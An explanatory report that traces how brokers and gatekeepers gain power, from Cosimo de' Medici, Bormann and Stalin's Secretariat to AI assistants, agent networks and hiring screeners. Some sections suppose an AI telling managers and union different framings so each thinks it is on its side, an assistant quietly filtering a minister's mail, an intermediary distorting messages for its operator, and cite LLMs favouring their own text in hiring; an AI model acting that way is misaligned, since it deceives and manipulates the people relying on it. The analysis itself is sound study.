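The new men turned to the Medici later. Wars with Milan and Lucca between 1424 and 1433 brought taxes heavy enough to wipe out family fortunes. Officials assessed these taxes by neighbourhood, so a powerful neighbour helped. The new men first organised through religious brotherhoods, but after the oligarchs abolished these, the new men had to beg individual patricians for protection. Most patricians had married into the oligarchs' circle and could not easily help, but the Medici could. In 1426 Rinaldo asked Cosimo's father, Giovanni, to join him in excluding new men from office. Giovanni declined, saying he opposed all factions.

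Padgett and Ansell conclude that the Medici party existed before Cosimo saw how he could use it. The first evidence of the Medici coordinating to manipulate elections dates from 1427. They seem to have learned quickly after that, since all four of their recorded marriages from 1430 to 1434 were in Santo Spirito, a quarter that the oligarchs had neglected. Padgett and Ansell's conclusion is plausible, but four marriages are a small sample, and a family that was good at hiding its plans would leave little evidence of earlier ones.

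Padgett's larger collection of marriages supports part of the 1993 article's account. Between 1378 and 1404, marriages among three families formed circles more often than expected by chance, as they should have if the oligarchs were closing ranks. But the older system of separate neighbourhood hierarchies had broken down by the 1340s, a generation before the revolt that the article blamed for the breakdown.

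### Robust action

Padgett and Ansell call Cosimo's style of control robust action. He acted in ways that each party could interpret differently, and he kept his options open. The idea came from Eric Leifer's research on chess, which found that experts in evenly balanced positions often choose moves that leave them several lines of play. Healy (2003), in *Robust Action*, adds that ambiguity is most useful in contests whose outcome nobody knows in advance.

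Cosimo served only three two-month terms as head of the council and about a year on a board that handled the state's debts. He almost never gave a public speech. Scribes kept extensive verbatim records of the city's advisory meetings, so his silence is probably not just a gap in the archives. He answered passionate pleas with something like "Yes my son, I shall look into that". When Neri Capponi, a prominent citizen, asked him to speak more clearly, he replied, "Learn my language!"

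Cosimo's loans to the city could be interpreted in several ways. During the wars, he used his bank to cover much of Florence's short-term debt. This was good business, since the state paid above-average interest, but many citizens saw a rich man rescuing the republic. The lending also brought him a seat on the debt board, which his supporters continued to dominate after he left. An opponent who accused him of any one motive would have had trouble ruling out the other two.

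Cosimo's vague replies could keep fooling suspicious Florentines because his mixed following made his interests hard to guess. New men could believe he was their champion because he helped some of them when other patricians would not. His patrician in-laws could tell themselves that he was only using the new men to defeat the oligarchs. The two groups rarely met in private to compare what they had heard, and they trusted each other so little that they might not have believed each other if they had.

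Cosimo faced what Padgett and Ansell call the contradiction between judge and boss. The founder of a political order needs others to accept its rules as fair, so he must look like a judge with no stake in the outcome. He also wants the order to keep serving him, as a boss would, but if he intervenes openly to get his way, people stop trusting him as a judge. Cosimo eased this contradiction by waiting for requests and granting those that happened to suit him. Other people then tried to work out what he wanted and did it for him. The oligarchs, meanwhile, had to attack openly to protect their fortunes, and neutral citizens came to see them as the selfish party.

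It is unclear how passive Cosimo really was. Vespasiano, who wrote about him later in the century, reported that Cosimo arranged things so that someone else appeared to have started them, which sounds more like careful planning than patience. Padgett and Ansell accept that nobody can now tell which of his goals came first, so their theory better explains how his silence worked than why he kept it.

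Cosimo seems to have kept people apart even after he won. Padgett found that the Medici under Cosimo married into troublesome old families, including the Strozzi and the Pazzi, while a gap opened in the marriage network at the centre of the elite. Cosimo's grandson Lorenzo married his relatives mostly to political allies, and the gap closed. The regime fell soon after Lorenzo's death, but Padgett regards the link between the gap closing and the fall as speculative.

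### Money, war and luck

The loan figures suggest that the Medici bank mattered a great deal. Starnini concludes that marriages describe the balance of power during the struggle better than loans do, but that credit probably explains who won. However, high betweenness in the loan network is weak evidence of brokerage, because a bank that lends to 21 families who do not lend to each other will score highly even if it never passes anything between them.

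Wealth alone can't have given the Medici control of Florence. The Strozzi were richer, with 296,250 florins in 1427 to the Medici's 199,672, and the Alberti had been the pope's main bankers before the Medici but still went into exile. But Cosimo's money was easier to move than many rivals' money. He could lend it to the city in a crisis, and before his exile he sent much of it out of Florence and used some to win friends in Venice. The bank probably gave him the means to use his position, and a poorer family in the same position might have achieved little.

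Padgett and Ansell agree that the workers' revolt and the cost of the wars were the ultimate causes of the change. The Medici's position in their network helps explain why they benefited from the crisis, but without the crisis they might have remained a well-connected family on the edge of the elite.

Luck also played a part. Cosimo's position between the parties did not protect him from arrest in 1433. According to Slovaronline, the commission that tried him for treason chose exile over execution because enough of its members were moderates. The following year, the council lottery happened to select more Medici supporters than the oligarchs wanted. If either event had gone the other way, few people would now study the Medici as brokers. The case shows that a broker can come to rule a state, but not how often this happens, because nobody has counted the families in Florence or elsewhere who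 stood between rival groups and gained nothing from it.

### What carries over to an AI system

An AI system that deals with each party separately could easily copy part of Cosimo's method. Suppose one system advises both a company's managers and its union on a new shift pattern. It might describe the plan to the managers as a saving and to the union as protection against layoffs. Both descriptions could be true, and each side could think the system was on its side.

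Most AI assistants act on request, as Cosimo did, but much of his power came from choosing which requests to grant. An assistant has some of that choice only if it can rank, delay or refuse requests. The judge and boss problem also applies if the company that runs the assistant presents it as neutral but earns more from some outcomes than others.

The comparison is weaker where it depends on keeping the parties apart. The managers and the union can save the system's messages, meet without it, and compare what it told each of them. They will see any contradiction, and a written record is harder to dismiss than a rival's word. Cosimo's short, obscure remarks left much less to compare. An AI agent that has to state a price or agree a contract also cannot be as vague as he was.

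Records help only if the parties can see them and are willing to share them. If the company keeps every conversation and each customer sees only its own, the company knows what both sides have heard, and the customers are not much better off than Cosimo's followers.

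## How has control over access and appointments become power?

Cosimo de' Medici gained power by acting as an intermediary between families that had little to do with one another. An official can do something similar inside a single government or company. The official can control access by deciding which people, letters and facts reach the leader, who still makes the decisions, but only about what the official lets through. The official can also control appointments by filling posts with people who then have a reason to support him or her. An official may have only one of these powers, like a private secretary who runs the leader's diary but can't give anyone a job, or a personnel officer who fills hundreds of posts but rarely meets the leader.

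### The antechamber

The German jurist Carl Schmitt analysed the power of access in a 1954 dialogue, published in Russian as *Разговор о власти и о доступе к властителю* ("Conversation on power and on access to the ruler") (Schmitt, 2007). His argument starts from the limits of the human body and mind. Even an absolute monarch gets tired and falls asleep, and he can take in only a small part of the reports, proposals and rumours that arrive every hour. He therefore depends on the people who inform him, and each of them has a share in his power, whether they are ministers or servants he happens to listen to.

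Schmitt calls the space around the ruler an antechamber, from which a corridor leads to the ruler's mind. Ministers and ambassadors wait in the antechamber beside confessors, doctors, valets and mistresses. He argues that an antechamber forms wherever some people have power over others, in small offices as well as palaces. He also argues that as one person makes more of the decisions, he loses touch with most of the people those decisions affect, and those in the corridor fight harder to control it.

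Rulers who resent this dependence often look for another source of information, but Schmitt thinks they only exchange one dependence for another. The caliph Harun al-Rashid went round the taverns of Baghdad in disguise to hear the truth, and had to rely on whatever people said there. Frederick the Great came to speak openly only with his valet, so the valet became influential. Schmitt accepts that good rules can prevent many abuses, but he thinks no constitution can abolish the antechamber.

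Schmitt had supported the Nazis, and the Americans interrogated him at Nuremberg after the war. Grimaldi (2019), in *The Solitude of Power*, reads the dialogue as partly self-defence by a man who wanted to look like an intellectual with no access to power. The dialogue mentions Stalin and Roosevelt but never Hitler. Such a motive doesn't make the argument wrong, but Schmitt supports it with anecdotes and a scene from a play by Schiller, and he says little about how much the number of informants matters. A ruler with twenty rival informants probably depends on each of them much less than a ruler with one, just as intermediaries in the London trading experiment could charge less when there were rival paths.

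### Bormann and the order of the files

In the 1930s Martin Bormann ran the office of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the Nazi party. The office sorted the files awaiting Hitler's signature by priority. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Bormann, Martin (1900–1945?)*, this sorting determined the standing of every Nazi institution and leader as well as the order of business. A department whose papers stayed at the bottom of the pile would have struggled to get a decision, however senior its head. Bormann gradually took control of all the paperwork that reached Hitler, and even Hess, his own superior, lost influence.

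In May 1941 Hess flew to Britain on his own initiative to negotiate peace. According to GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents and images, Bormann took over as head of the Party Chancellery two days later, and all party business then passed through him. He also managed Hitler's private assets, including his house in the Alps, and became Hitler's secretary in 1943. Bormann was a poor public speaker, but his power did not depend on speeches. According to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, he controlled Hitler's appointments calendar and sometimes kept out men as prominent as Hermann Göring.

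The accounts differ on how complete his control was. GHDI describes it as total, while Yad Vashem's "sometimes" suggests that Göring got in at other times. Someone who can occasionally turn away one of the most powerful men in the country has a great deal of power, but he isn't quite an essential intermediary.

### Borrowed power

Bormann stopped being Hitler's secretary on 30 April 1945, the day Hitler killed himself, and his next post, party minister, lasted two days, according to the Wikipedia article *Martin Bormann*. But the Nazi state was collapsing at the same time, so nobody can tell whether he would have kept any influence under a new leader in peacetime.

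The fall of Otto von Bismarck is a cleaner case, because the state survived it. Bismarck had created the German Empire and was its chancellor when the young Wilhelm II became Kaiser. The two men disagreed about many domestic and foreign matters, but Schmitt points out that the core of Bismarck's March 1890 resignation letter concerned who was allowed to talk to whom. Bismarck insisted that he could receive anyone he liked in his own house, and that the Kaiser could not hear a report from any minister unless Bismarck was in the room.

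Bismarck lost his office after Wilhelm wanted to hear from his ministers directly. Bismarck's resignation letter may exaggerate the importance of this dispute, since he wrote it with posterity in mind and may have preferred to fall over a constitutional principle. Still, even a statesman as experienced as Bismarck could keep ministers away from the Kaiser only while the Kaiser tolerated it.

### Stalin's Secretariat

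In April 1922 the Soviet party newspaper Pravda announced in *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* (1922) that the Communist Party's Central Committee had confirmed a three-man Secretariat headed by Stalin. The notice also gave the hours when people could visit them. Stalin was available on Tuesdays, Fridays and Saturdays from noon to three. McDermott's biography *Stalin* (2006) reports that most leading Bolsheviks apparently considered the job a dull administrative chore.

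Historians have usually explained Stalin's rise by his control of party appointments. *Stalin as General Secretary* (Harris, 2009) sets out this explanation before disputing it. In this account, Stalin appointed the party's local secretaries and gave them job security, and in return they voted for him at party congresses. He used their votes to remove his rivals, which left him free to appoint more secretaries. Historians call this a "circular flow of power". In McDermott's account of the standard view, Stalin's staff could also keep supporters of the opposition from becoming delegates. The resulting majorities demoted or expelled Trotsky, Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin in turn.

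Stalin spoke openly about the importance of appointments in his report to the party's congress in April 1923, *The Twelfth Congress of the R.C.P. (B.)* (Stalin, 1923). He argued that a correct policy was only half the job, and that the other half was finding people "able to accept these directives as their own". The Secretariat's Registration and Distribution Department had so far handled posts in party committees. Stalin wanted it to cover every branch of the administration and all the managers of industry, and it had already registered about 1,300 factory managers.

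The historian Alexander Podsheldolkin, who worked in the party's secret archives, counted 191 people who served as provincial party secretaries between the summer of 1922 and the autumn of 1923 (*The Origins of the Stalinist Bureaucracy*, 1991). Local members had elected only 97 of them, while the centre had recommended or appointed the other 94. From August 1922, a higher party body had to approve every provincial and district secretary. These officials had a lot to lose, since even the secretary of a party cell in a factory or village earned at least 30 roubles a month, more than four times the average wage. Senior officials also received extra food, housing and medical care.

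Stalin also controlled access. McDermott cites the political scientist Graeme Gill, who found that the general secretary had significant influence over the agenda of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, and over what information reached it. Stalin was also the only person who was a full member of all three of the Politburo, the Secretariat and the Orgburo, a committee that assigned important staff. He could therefore follow an appointment through all three bodies, while a rival might have had a say in one.

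### Did the appointees vote out of loyalty?

Harris doubts that the circular flow worked as historians describe it. In a later article, *The Bolshevik Party Transformed* (Harris, 2017), he points out that the party grew from 20,000 members in February 1917 to over 500,000 by the mid-1920s. The Secretariat could barely keep track of them, and one of its own records describes it as assigning officials "completely blindly". Harris found very little archival evidence that Stalin used the Secretariat to pick people loyal to him.

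Stalin's 1923 report gives an example of the muddle. The previous congress had ordered the Central Committee to send at least a thousand party workers from Moscow to other posts. The committee registered about 1,500 but moved only 700, of whom the districts considered about 300 more or less suitable. An office that struggled this much to match people to jobs would also have had trouble checking their private loyalties.

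In Harris's explanation, the secretaries supported Stalin because he defended their interests. Many local organisations were paralysed by feuds, and experienced administrators were scarce. In late 1923 Trotsky demanded that members elect all party committees and that the centre stop appointing officials. Secretaries who had to collect taxes and rebuild a ruined economy thought this would make their work harder, and they could also have lost their jobs. Stalin and his allies replied that elections everywhere would have to wait, an answer the secretaries had reason to prefer whether or not they felt grateful to him.

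McDermott accepts Harris's point but still considers the post crucial, and he also credits Stalin with persuasive policies and with presenting himself as Lenin's faithful follower. Podsheldolkin's count doesn't settle the dispute, because it covers how secretaries got their jobs, not how they voted or why. Harris is probably right about motives, but appointments still play a large role in his explanation. A secretary appointed by the centre had an obvious reason to oppose elections, even if he had never met Stalin and a clerk had picked his name from a list. Control over appointments can therefore create supporters even when nobody selects them for loyalty.

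It also helped Stalin survive the loss of his own patron. In December 1922 Lenin, by then very ill, dictated a letter warning that Stalin had gathered "unlimited authority" as general secretary. Eleven days later he suggested that the party find someone more polite and less capricious for the job. Lenin died in January 1924, and at the next party congress the leaders let only a select group of delegates hear the letter. Zinoviev and Kamenev wanted Stalin's help against Trotsky, and the party turned down Stalin's offers to resign.

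Bismarck had nobody who could keep him in office against the Kaiser's wishes. Stalin had allies in the Politburo and a party organisation full of people who preferred him to the alternatives. He was also lucky that Lenin was too ill to press for his removal. But the comparison suggests that control over access usually ends when the official loses the leader's favour, while control over posts can outlast it by giving the official other supporters.

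### AI systems at the leader's door

An AI assistant that sorts a minister's letters, prepares her morning briefing or fills her diary does much the same work as Bormann's office. Suppose she receives 400 messages a day and the assistant puts 20 at the top. She still makes every decision herself, but she may never hear about a problem described in message 21. A briefing can also misrepresent what it includes, but omissions are harder for her to notice because the briefing gives her nothing to check.

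In some ways, the assistant could make the antechamber less of a problem. Schmitt's argument depends on nobody at court being able to read everything. An AI system can read all 400 messages, so the minister can ask whether anyone has written about flooding and get an answer within seconds. She can also test the system in ways that Hitler could not test Bormann. Her staff could submit the same letter under the names of a party donor and an unknown pensioner, and compare where the two copies are ranked. Schmitt would object that she now depends on whoever runs the test, but she can also read twenty randomly chosen rejected messages herself, without trusting anyone's judgement about which ones matter.

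These checks only help if someone carries them out, and a busy minister has an assistant because she doesn't want to read everything herself. People who know her can still telephone, but a stranger who can reach her only through the inbox depends much more on how the assistant ranks messages.

Bormann used the files to get what he wanted. An AI system that ranks letters badly may damage a department as much as he did, but if its errors are random, they give nobody a reliable advantage. An operator or developer gains power when they can adjust the ranking to favour some senders. One company could also supply AI assistants to hundreds of offices, and so influence far more decisions than a private secretary with one employer.

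### AI systems that screen job applicants

Hiring is closer to what Stalin's Secretariat did. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) report in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that employers now routinely use large language models to screen and rank candidates, while applicants use the same kinds of model to write their résumés. They tested whether a model favours text it generated.

The researchers started with 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, written by real job seekers before AI writing tools became common. They removed the short summary of the applicant's strengths from each résumé, gave a model the rest, and had it write a new summary of ordinary length. The same model was then given only the two summaries, in random order, and picked the stronger one.

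The researchers measured bias as how much more often a model picked its own summary than the human one. After they controlled for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the difference ranged from 67 to 82 percentage points across the major models. Since a model had to pick one of the two, this means the models chose their own summaries about 84% to 91% of the time.

Some of this may be because the models wrote better summaries, since controls for length and tone can't fully capture whether a paragraph is convincing. Xu and colleagues therefore also asked 18 people to judge pairs of summaries without knowing the source of each. This is a fairly thin check, because each person judged 30 pairs and only three people worked on each comparison between two sources.

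It is also unclear how much the models favoured their own text in particular, rather than machine-written text in general. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 69 points over those from LLaMA 3.3-70B and by 28 points over those from GPT-4o. But GPT-4o, whose bias against human writing exceeded 80 points, had no consistent preference for its own summaries over those of other models. An applicant who writes her own summary is at a disadvantage in either case, so the distinction matters more to someone choosing an AI tool.

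Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in the 24 occupations to estimate the effect on jobs. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. If 10% of the people who wrote their own were shortlisted, about 12% to 16% of those who used the employer's model would be. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and narrower in agriculture and the arts.

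In a real company the effect could well be smaller, because the screening system would normally see an applicant's work history as well as the summary. However, if the system turns away a good candidate, the mistake is hard to correct because interviewers never meet that person, whereas they can still reject a weak candidate it lets through.

Xu and colleagues also tried two remedies. They told the models to ignore where a résumé came from and judge only its substance, and they combined each model's vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These measures reduced the bias against human writing by between 17% and 63%. Even the largest reduction would only lower a bias of 80 points to about 30. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the larger models in the study tended to be more biased than the small ones, so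 greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

### Would the people it selects be loyal?

A biased screening system affects who gets a job, but the people it selects have little reason to support it. They usually don't know which model read their résumés, or that its bias toward their style of writing helped them. Stalin's secretaries, by contrast, knew who could move or dismiss them. An applicant who gets through the screening goes to work for a manager, and the manager, not the screening system, can promote her.

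Harris's explanation suggests how support could arise without gratitude. The secretaries defended a system of appointments because they had done well out of it. If applicants learned that one company's model favoured its own writing, many would pay to use it, and those who had already paid would have some reason to want employers to keep using it. That would help the company sell its product, but these customers would be offering much weaker support than delegates who will vote to expel a rival.

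A person with access to the system's instructions could use it more deliberately. Stalin wanted officials who would accept the party's directives as their own. A director could similarly tell a screening system to look for applicants whose past writing agrees with her plans. The staff she hired would support her for as long as they agreed with her, and they would never need to know why she had hired them. If she also wanted them to feel that they owed her their jobs, she would have to tell them what she had done, and any of them could then expose it.

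## When is an AI system a broker, and in which role?

An AI system that sorts a minister's letters stands between her and the people who write to her, but many AI systems don't stand between anyone. Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant how to word a complaint about her broken boiler, then edits the draft and sends it to her landlord herself. The assistant may influence what she writes, but it passes nothing between her and the landlord, so it is a tool rather than a broker.

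### Tools, brokers and controllers of ties

The assistant becomes a broker if it sends the complaint, receives the landlord's reply and summarizes it for the tenant, provided that she and the landlord don't also talk directly. This change can be easy to miss because it may only require giving the assistant access to her email. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on personal AI assistants, argues that an assistant should never change roles silently. One role it describes is the mediator, which helps a user understand another person or rehearse a difficult conversation, without claiming to represent both sides. In this report's terms, that mediator is a tool until it starts to carry messages.

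A letting agency might also use an AI system to decide which applicants each landlord hears about. Such a system is a controller of ties, meaning that it decides who has a tie to whom or who sees what. It need not carry any messages between a landlord and a tenant, who can deal with each other directly once they have met.

Some teams of AI agents have a controller. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "communication facilitator" that sets the format of messages, manages how much agents can send and holds back some exchanges. The usual measures of brokerage can miss such a controller, because if it has no ties of its own, its betweenness is zero, even if it decided which agents could connect.

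Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) discuss both positions in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review of research on groups that mix people and AI agents. They predict that an AI broker between separate groups of people will spread information faster and bring each group new ideas. They also predict that it will distort the information by compressing and translating it, and that it may make the groups more alike.

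They label this prediction a conjecture, and the evidence they cite is mixed. They report that AI systems working on their own produce work that becomes less varied over time. But in research by Shiiku and colleagues (2025), mixed groups of people and AI kept their variety longer than groups of AI alone. An AI broker between two lively groups of people might therefore do less to make them alike than the prediction suggests.

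Hemmatian and colleagues consider a controller, which they call an "AI edge controller", more consequential than a broker. They don't label this claim a conjecture, and it has some experimental support. In work by McKee and colleagues (2023), an AI planner raised cooperation among people by changing who had ties to whom. But Hemmatian and colleagues also predict that a controller can shift a group more than any single member could. They describe no experiment that compares the two, so this prediction is still a guess. They say that many of their claims are "educated, falsifiable conjectures" and propose tests, such as putting a person and then an AI system in the same position in a network.

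They also stretch the idea of a controller to cover AI that doesn't change anyone's ties but makes people's language and attention more alike. A writing tool that thousands of people use separately could do that. The effect might matter a great deal, but it would not give the tool any control over who deals with whom.

Control over ties doesn't always make much difference. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) describes a simulated consultancy staffed by AI agents that email others on their contact lists. When the researchers varied how many agents could reach one another, the scores of the consultancy's proposals barely changed.

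### Five kinds of broker

Once a system counts as a broker, its role depends on whom it connects. In *Structures of Mediation*, the sociologists Gould and Fernandez (1989) divided the people in a network into groups that don't overlap. They then defined five roles, according to which of the source, the broker and the receiver, if any, belong to the same group.

A *coordinator* passes things between two members of its own group. The AI consultancy's research director is an AI agent that manages several research agents. It is a coordinator for any two of them that can't email each other.

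A *gatekeeper* brings things into its own group from outside. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system of seven AI agents in which one, the Concierge, turns a user's vague request into a precise task for the others. No other agent may ask the user what she meant, so if the Concierge misunderstands her, the rest will work on the wrong task. The Concierge keeps no memory of conversations between projects, so it cannot build up the kind of information advantage that a human gatekeeper gains over the years.

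A *representative* passes things from its own group to outsiders. In the AI consultancy, the communication director has this role because it writes the final proposal. The researchers judge the whole organisation's performance and ethics by that document, so the other agents' work counts only as far as the director includes it.

A *liaison* connects two groups and belongs to neither. *Intelligent Software Web Agents* (2021) describes several older designs for software brokers that manage dealings between online service providers and their customers. A travel company's AI assistant has the same role when it passes a guest's questions to a hotel and returns the hotel's answers.

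An *itinerant* broker connects two members of a group it doesn't belong to. LibreTexts' *Brokerage* calls this role the consultant. An AI note-taker from an outside company plays this role when it summarises one colleague's remarks for another who missed the meeting. Kwon and colleagues repeat Fernandez and Gould's example of a Federal Reserve Bank, through which the smaller banks in a city settle many of their transactions instead of dealing with each other. The Reserve Bank is an itinerant broker if one counts the smaller banks as one group and the Reserve Bank as an outsider.

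A broker's role may affect what it is good at. The William T. Grant Foundation, writing about people who bring research to practitioners, suggests that a gatekeeper is well placed to filter information because they speak the same language as the people receiving it. A liaison may find it easier to combine what two specialised groups know. The role probably matters less for AI systems, since a model trained on the writing of both engineers and lawyers can use either group's language whichever side it works for.

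### One assistant, counted twice

*brokerage* (Butts, 2024), the manual page for a program that counts these roles, defines party B as a broker from person A to person C if A has a tie to B, B has a tie to C, and A has no direct tie to C. Brokerage from C to A counts separately.

Suppose a furniture firm uses an AI assistant that exchanges messages with three of its staff (a buyer, a designer and an accountant) and two suppliers (a timber merchant and a paint merchant). The buyer also talks directly to the designer and to the timber merchant. No other two of these people talk directly to each other.

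Five people make 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs. The buyer's two direct ties remove four of these, because each tie runs both ways, and the assistant brokers the other 16. Its role in each pair depends on which group we assign it to. We could assign it to the furniture firm, which deployed it, or to the developer that trained it.

| Role | Source → broker → receiver | Assistant as a member of the firm | Assistant as a member of its developer |
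|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | A → A → A | 4 | 0 |
| Gatekeeper | A → B → B | 5 | 0 |
| Representative | A → A → B | 5 | 0 |
| Itinerant | A → B → A | 2 | 6 |
| Liaison | A → B → C | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 16 | 16 |

When the accountant asks the paint merchant for an invoice through the assistant, the assistant is the firm's representative if it is coded as a member of the firm and a liaison if it is coded as an outsider. When it passes a note from the designer to the accountant, the same recoding changes its role from coordinator to itinerant broker. The ties are the same under both codings, and so are the assistant's betweenness (7.5) and constraint scores, because neither measure takes account of groups.

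(The count slightly flatters the assistant. The buyer can also carry messages between the designer and the timber merchant, and the rule gives both brokers full credit. LibreTexts describes a weighted version that splits the credit, which would reduce the assistant's total from 16 to 15.)

Suppose that an engineer at the developer reads the assistant's conversations but never writes back. This adds five pairs, one from each of the five people to the engineer. If the assistant belongs to the developer, it is a gatekeeper in all five, because it brings outsiders' information into its own company. If it belongs to the firm, it is a representative for the three employees and a liaison for the two suppliers. The furniture firm might be happy for the assistant to report faults to the developer as its representative, but less happy for it to pass on the firm's prices as the developer's gatekeeper.

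These numbers describe opportunities and are easy to overinterpret. LibreTexts warns that any division of a network into groups, even a random one, will produce brokers. In its example network of ten organisations, two seemed to do most of the brokering between government bodies, private organisations and welfare specialists, but neither looked very unusual compared with what chance would produce.

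### What decides which group an AI system belongs to?

A human employee's contract usually makes her group obvious, but an AI assistant could be assigned to at least two groups. The choice matters because people expect a broker called a representative to side with its own group and one called a liaison to be more even-handed.

Deployment is the easiest test to apply. The furniture firm pays for the assistant, decides which mailboxes it can read and can switch it off. But a company can deploy a system without knowing much about how it will behave. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a problem of unequal information, like that of an employer who can't see everything an employee knows or does. A firm that calls the assistant "ours" may learn only after an expensive mistake that the assistant doesn't handle suppliers as an employee would.

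Grouping assistants by who trained them gives a different answer, and an odd one when many customers use the same model. If the timber merchant's assistant comes from the same developer, this test puts both assistants in one group, although they are bargaining against each other over the price of oak. This grouping is useful for studying how far one developer could reach into many companies at once, but it helps little in predicting what either assistant will do in a particular negotiation.

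The best test of an AI system's role is probably whose instructions it follows when they conflict. Suppose the firm tells its assistant to write to the timber merchant before the paint merchant, and to claim falsely that a rival has offered a lower price. The assistant follows the first instruction but refuses the second, because its developer trained it not to lie to outsiders. It acts as the firm's representative in choosing whom to approach, but the developer's rules limit what it may say. The firm could find this out before relying on the assistant by running a trial with instructions that conflict with the developer's rules.

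This test has its own drawbacks. The answer can differ from one subject to another, and a new version of the model may change it overnight. Where no single answer holds, it is better to count the roles both ways than to pick one and hide the choice. (Whose interests the system serves is a further matter, since a company may write the instructions and still gain little from them.)

Gould and Fernandez's scheme puts each party in only one group. The network researcher David Krackhardt pointed out in 1999 that a broker can belong to two. Kwon and colleagues explain that this can be uncomfortable if both groups are close-knit and the broker is their only link, because each group watches the broker and expects it to follow that group's rules. Such a broker has less freedom than an outsider with the same ties. An AI assistant that must satisfy both its developer's rules and its operator's instructions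 may be in a similar position, though the two companies need not be close-knit and may not look at the assistant's conversations often.

### Government bodies that had to stay neutral

The people a broker connects also form their own view of which side it is on, and this can affect how much influence it has. *A Dilemma of State Power* (Fernandez and Gould, 1994) studied the organisations involved in making American health policy and found that some brokerage positions gave government bodies influence only if those bodies stayed impartial.

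An agency that stands between hospitals and insurers can influence both as long as it appears to have no agenda of its own. If it uses its position to push its own policy, it may lose the influence that made the position valuable. Cosimo de' Medici had much the same difficulty, since he had to look like a judge while acting as a boss.

If the result also holds for AI systems, one that presents itself as a neutral go-between has more to lose by taking sides than one that openly works for a single party. The paint merchant expects the furniture firm's own assistant to argue for a low price and can allow for it, but would have better reason to object if an assistant that claimed to serve both sides did the same. However, government bodies also make rules and spend public money, so other organisations have reasons besides brokerage to listen to them. The study is a reason to test whether impartiality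 matters for AI brokers, but it is not yet evidence that it does.

### Brokers among AI agents on Moltbook

Some researchers have looked for brokers among AI agents. Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. AI agents post, comment and vote there in topic-based communities. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from the site's first twelve days for *Let There Be Claws*. Of the agents that commented, 63% did so in only one community, while one commented in 250. Price and colleagues conclude that the few wide-ranging agents occupy structural holes and can shape what passes between communities.

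The pattern is real, but that interpretation is doubtful because many accounts had little time to visit a second community. Half of the accounts were active for less than two and a half minutes, and the 46% that posted or commented exactly once could not have appeared in two communities.

The network may also have had few structural holes to bridge. When Price and colleagues grouped agents by who commented on whose posts, about 70% of the ties ran between groups. A broker gains little from linking two groups whose members already comment on each other's posts.

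An agent can also comment widely without carrying anything from one group to another. An account that pasted the same advertisement into 250 communities would look like a great connector. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) mapped 22,021 agents and found that an agent's betweenness correlated strongly (0.875) with the number of others it commented on or replied to. High betweenness on Moltbook may therefore mostly indicate a talkative account, much as low constraint among managers may mostly indicate many contacts.

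Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, provide a better check because they compared the site with random networks in which each agent had as many ties as it had on Moltbook. In a sample of 5,000 agents, they found fewer connected groups of three than chance would produce. Brokers need open chains, in which one agent links two others that have no tie to each other, and these were also less common than chance would produce. Moltbook seems to have offered fewer opportunities for brokerage than its volume of comments would suggest.

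The exchanges were also shallow. In Price and colleagues' data, only about 1% of the ties between commenters and authors ran both ways. Li and colleagues, who also counted replies to comments, found 13%, but there was only one reply for every 25 comments. An agent that comments and never reads the replies learns very little that it could take elsewhere. None of the three studies traced information from one community to another, which would provide the most direct evidence of brokerage.

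It is also impossible to tell how much of this behaviour came from the agents. People choose an agent's instructions and can tell it what to post, and the site had only weak checks on whether an account belonged to an AI agent. Hou and Ji therefore treat Moltbook as a mixed system of people and AI. For example, someone promoting a new cryptocurrency could have told an agent to comment everywhere, and the agent would then appear on the map as a broker.

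The site's software may have had more influence than any of these accounts. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes, and Price and colleagues suggest that public vote counts and trending feeds may have helped concentrate attention this way. Software that picks the trending posts is a controller of ties because it affects which agents come across each other, but a map of who commented on whom doesn't show it.

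## How far does an AI intermediary shape what each side sees?

An AI intermediary that carries messages between people can also change those messages. In 2020 Jeffrey Hancock, Mor Naaman and Karen Levy proposed studying this as AI-mediated communication. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes the term as covering exchanges in which an AI system helps produce or transform people's messages. In an early experiment, Hohenstein and Jung offered pairs of people short AI-written replies as they talked. The suggestions changed how people wrote and made them trust their partners more, perhaps because the suggestions used more positive language.

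A changed message doesn't always mean the intermediary has a control advantage. Suppose Nadia owns a café and Tomasz, a Polish-speaking builder, is refitting its kitchen. She types him an email saying that a week's delay is probably fine, that the floor may be damp, and that she can't pay the next instalment before the 14th. Her AI assistant polishes the email. His sorts it into his inbox, translates and summarises it, and drafts his answer.

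Either assistant could make an error, such as turning the 14th into the 4th. It could have a steady bias, such as making most things sound more certain, so that "may be damp" becomes "is damp". Or it could distort the message selectively to serve someone, as might happen if the company that runs Tomasz's assistant also sold damp-proofing and wanted him to worry about the floor. Only selective distortion is a control advantage, because someone is deciding what passes between the two sides for their own benefit.

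Tomasz would read that the floor is damp whether the assistant was steadily biased or distorted selectively, so this one message can't show which it was. A message where overstating the customer's claim would hurt the company helps tell them apart. If another customer writes that her floor may be dry, a steadily biased assistant will report that it is dry and lose the company a sale, while one that distorts selectively will keep the "may" to protect the sale.

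### Rewording the email

Nadia would probably send whatever her assistant gave her. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on three political proposals each. The writers rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used either the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to write a new paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

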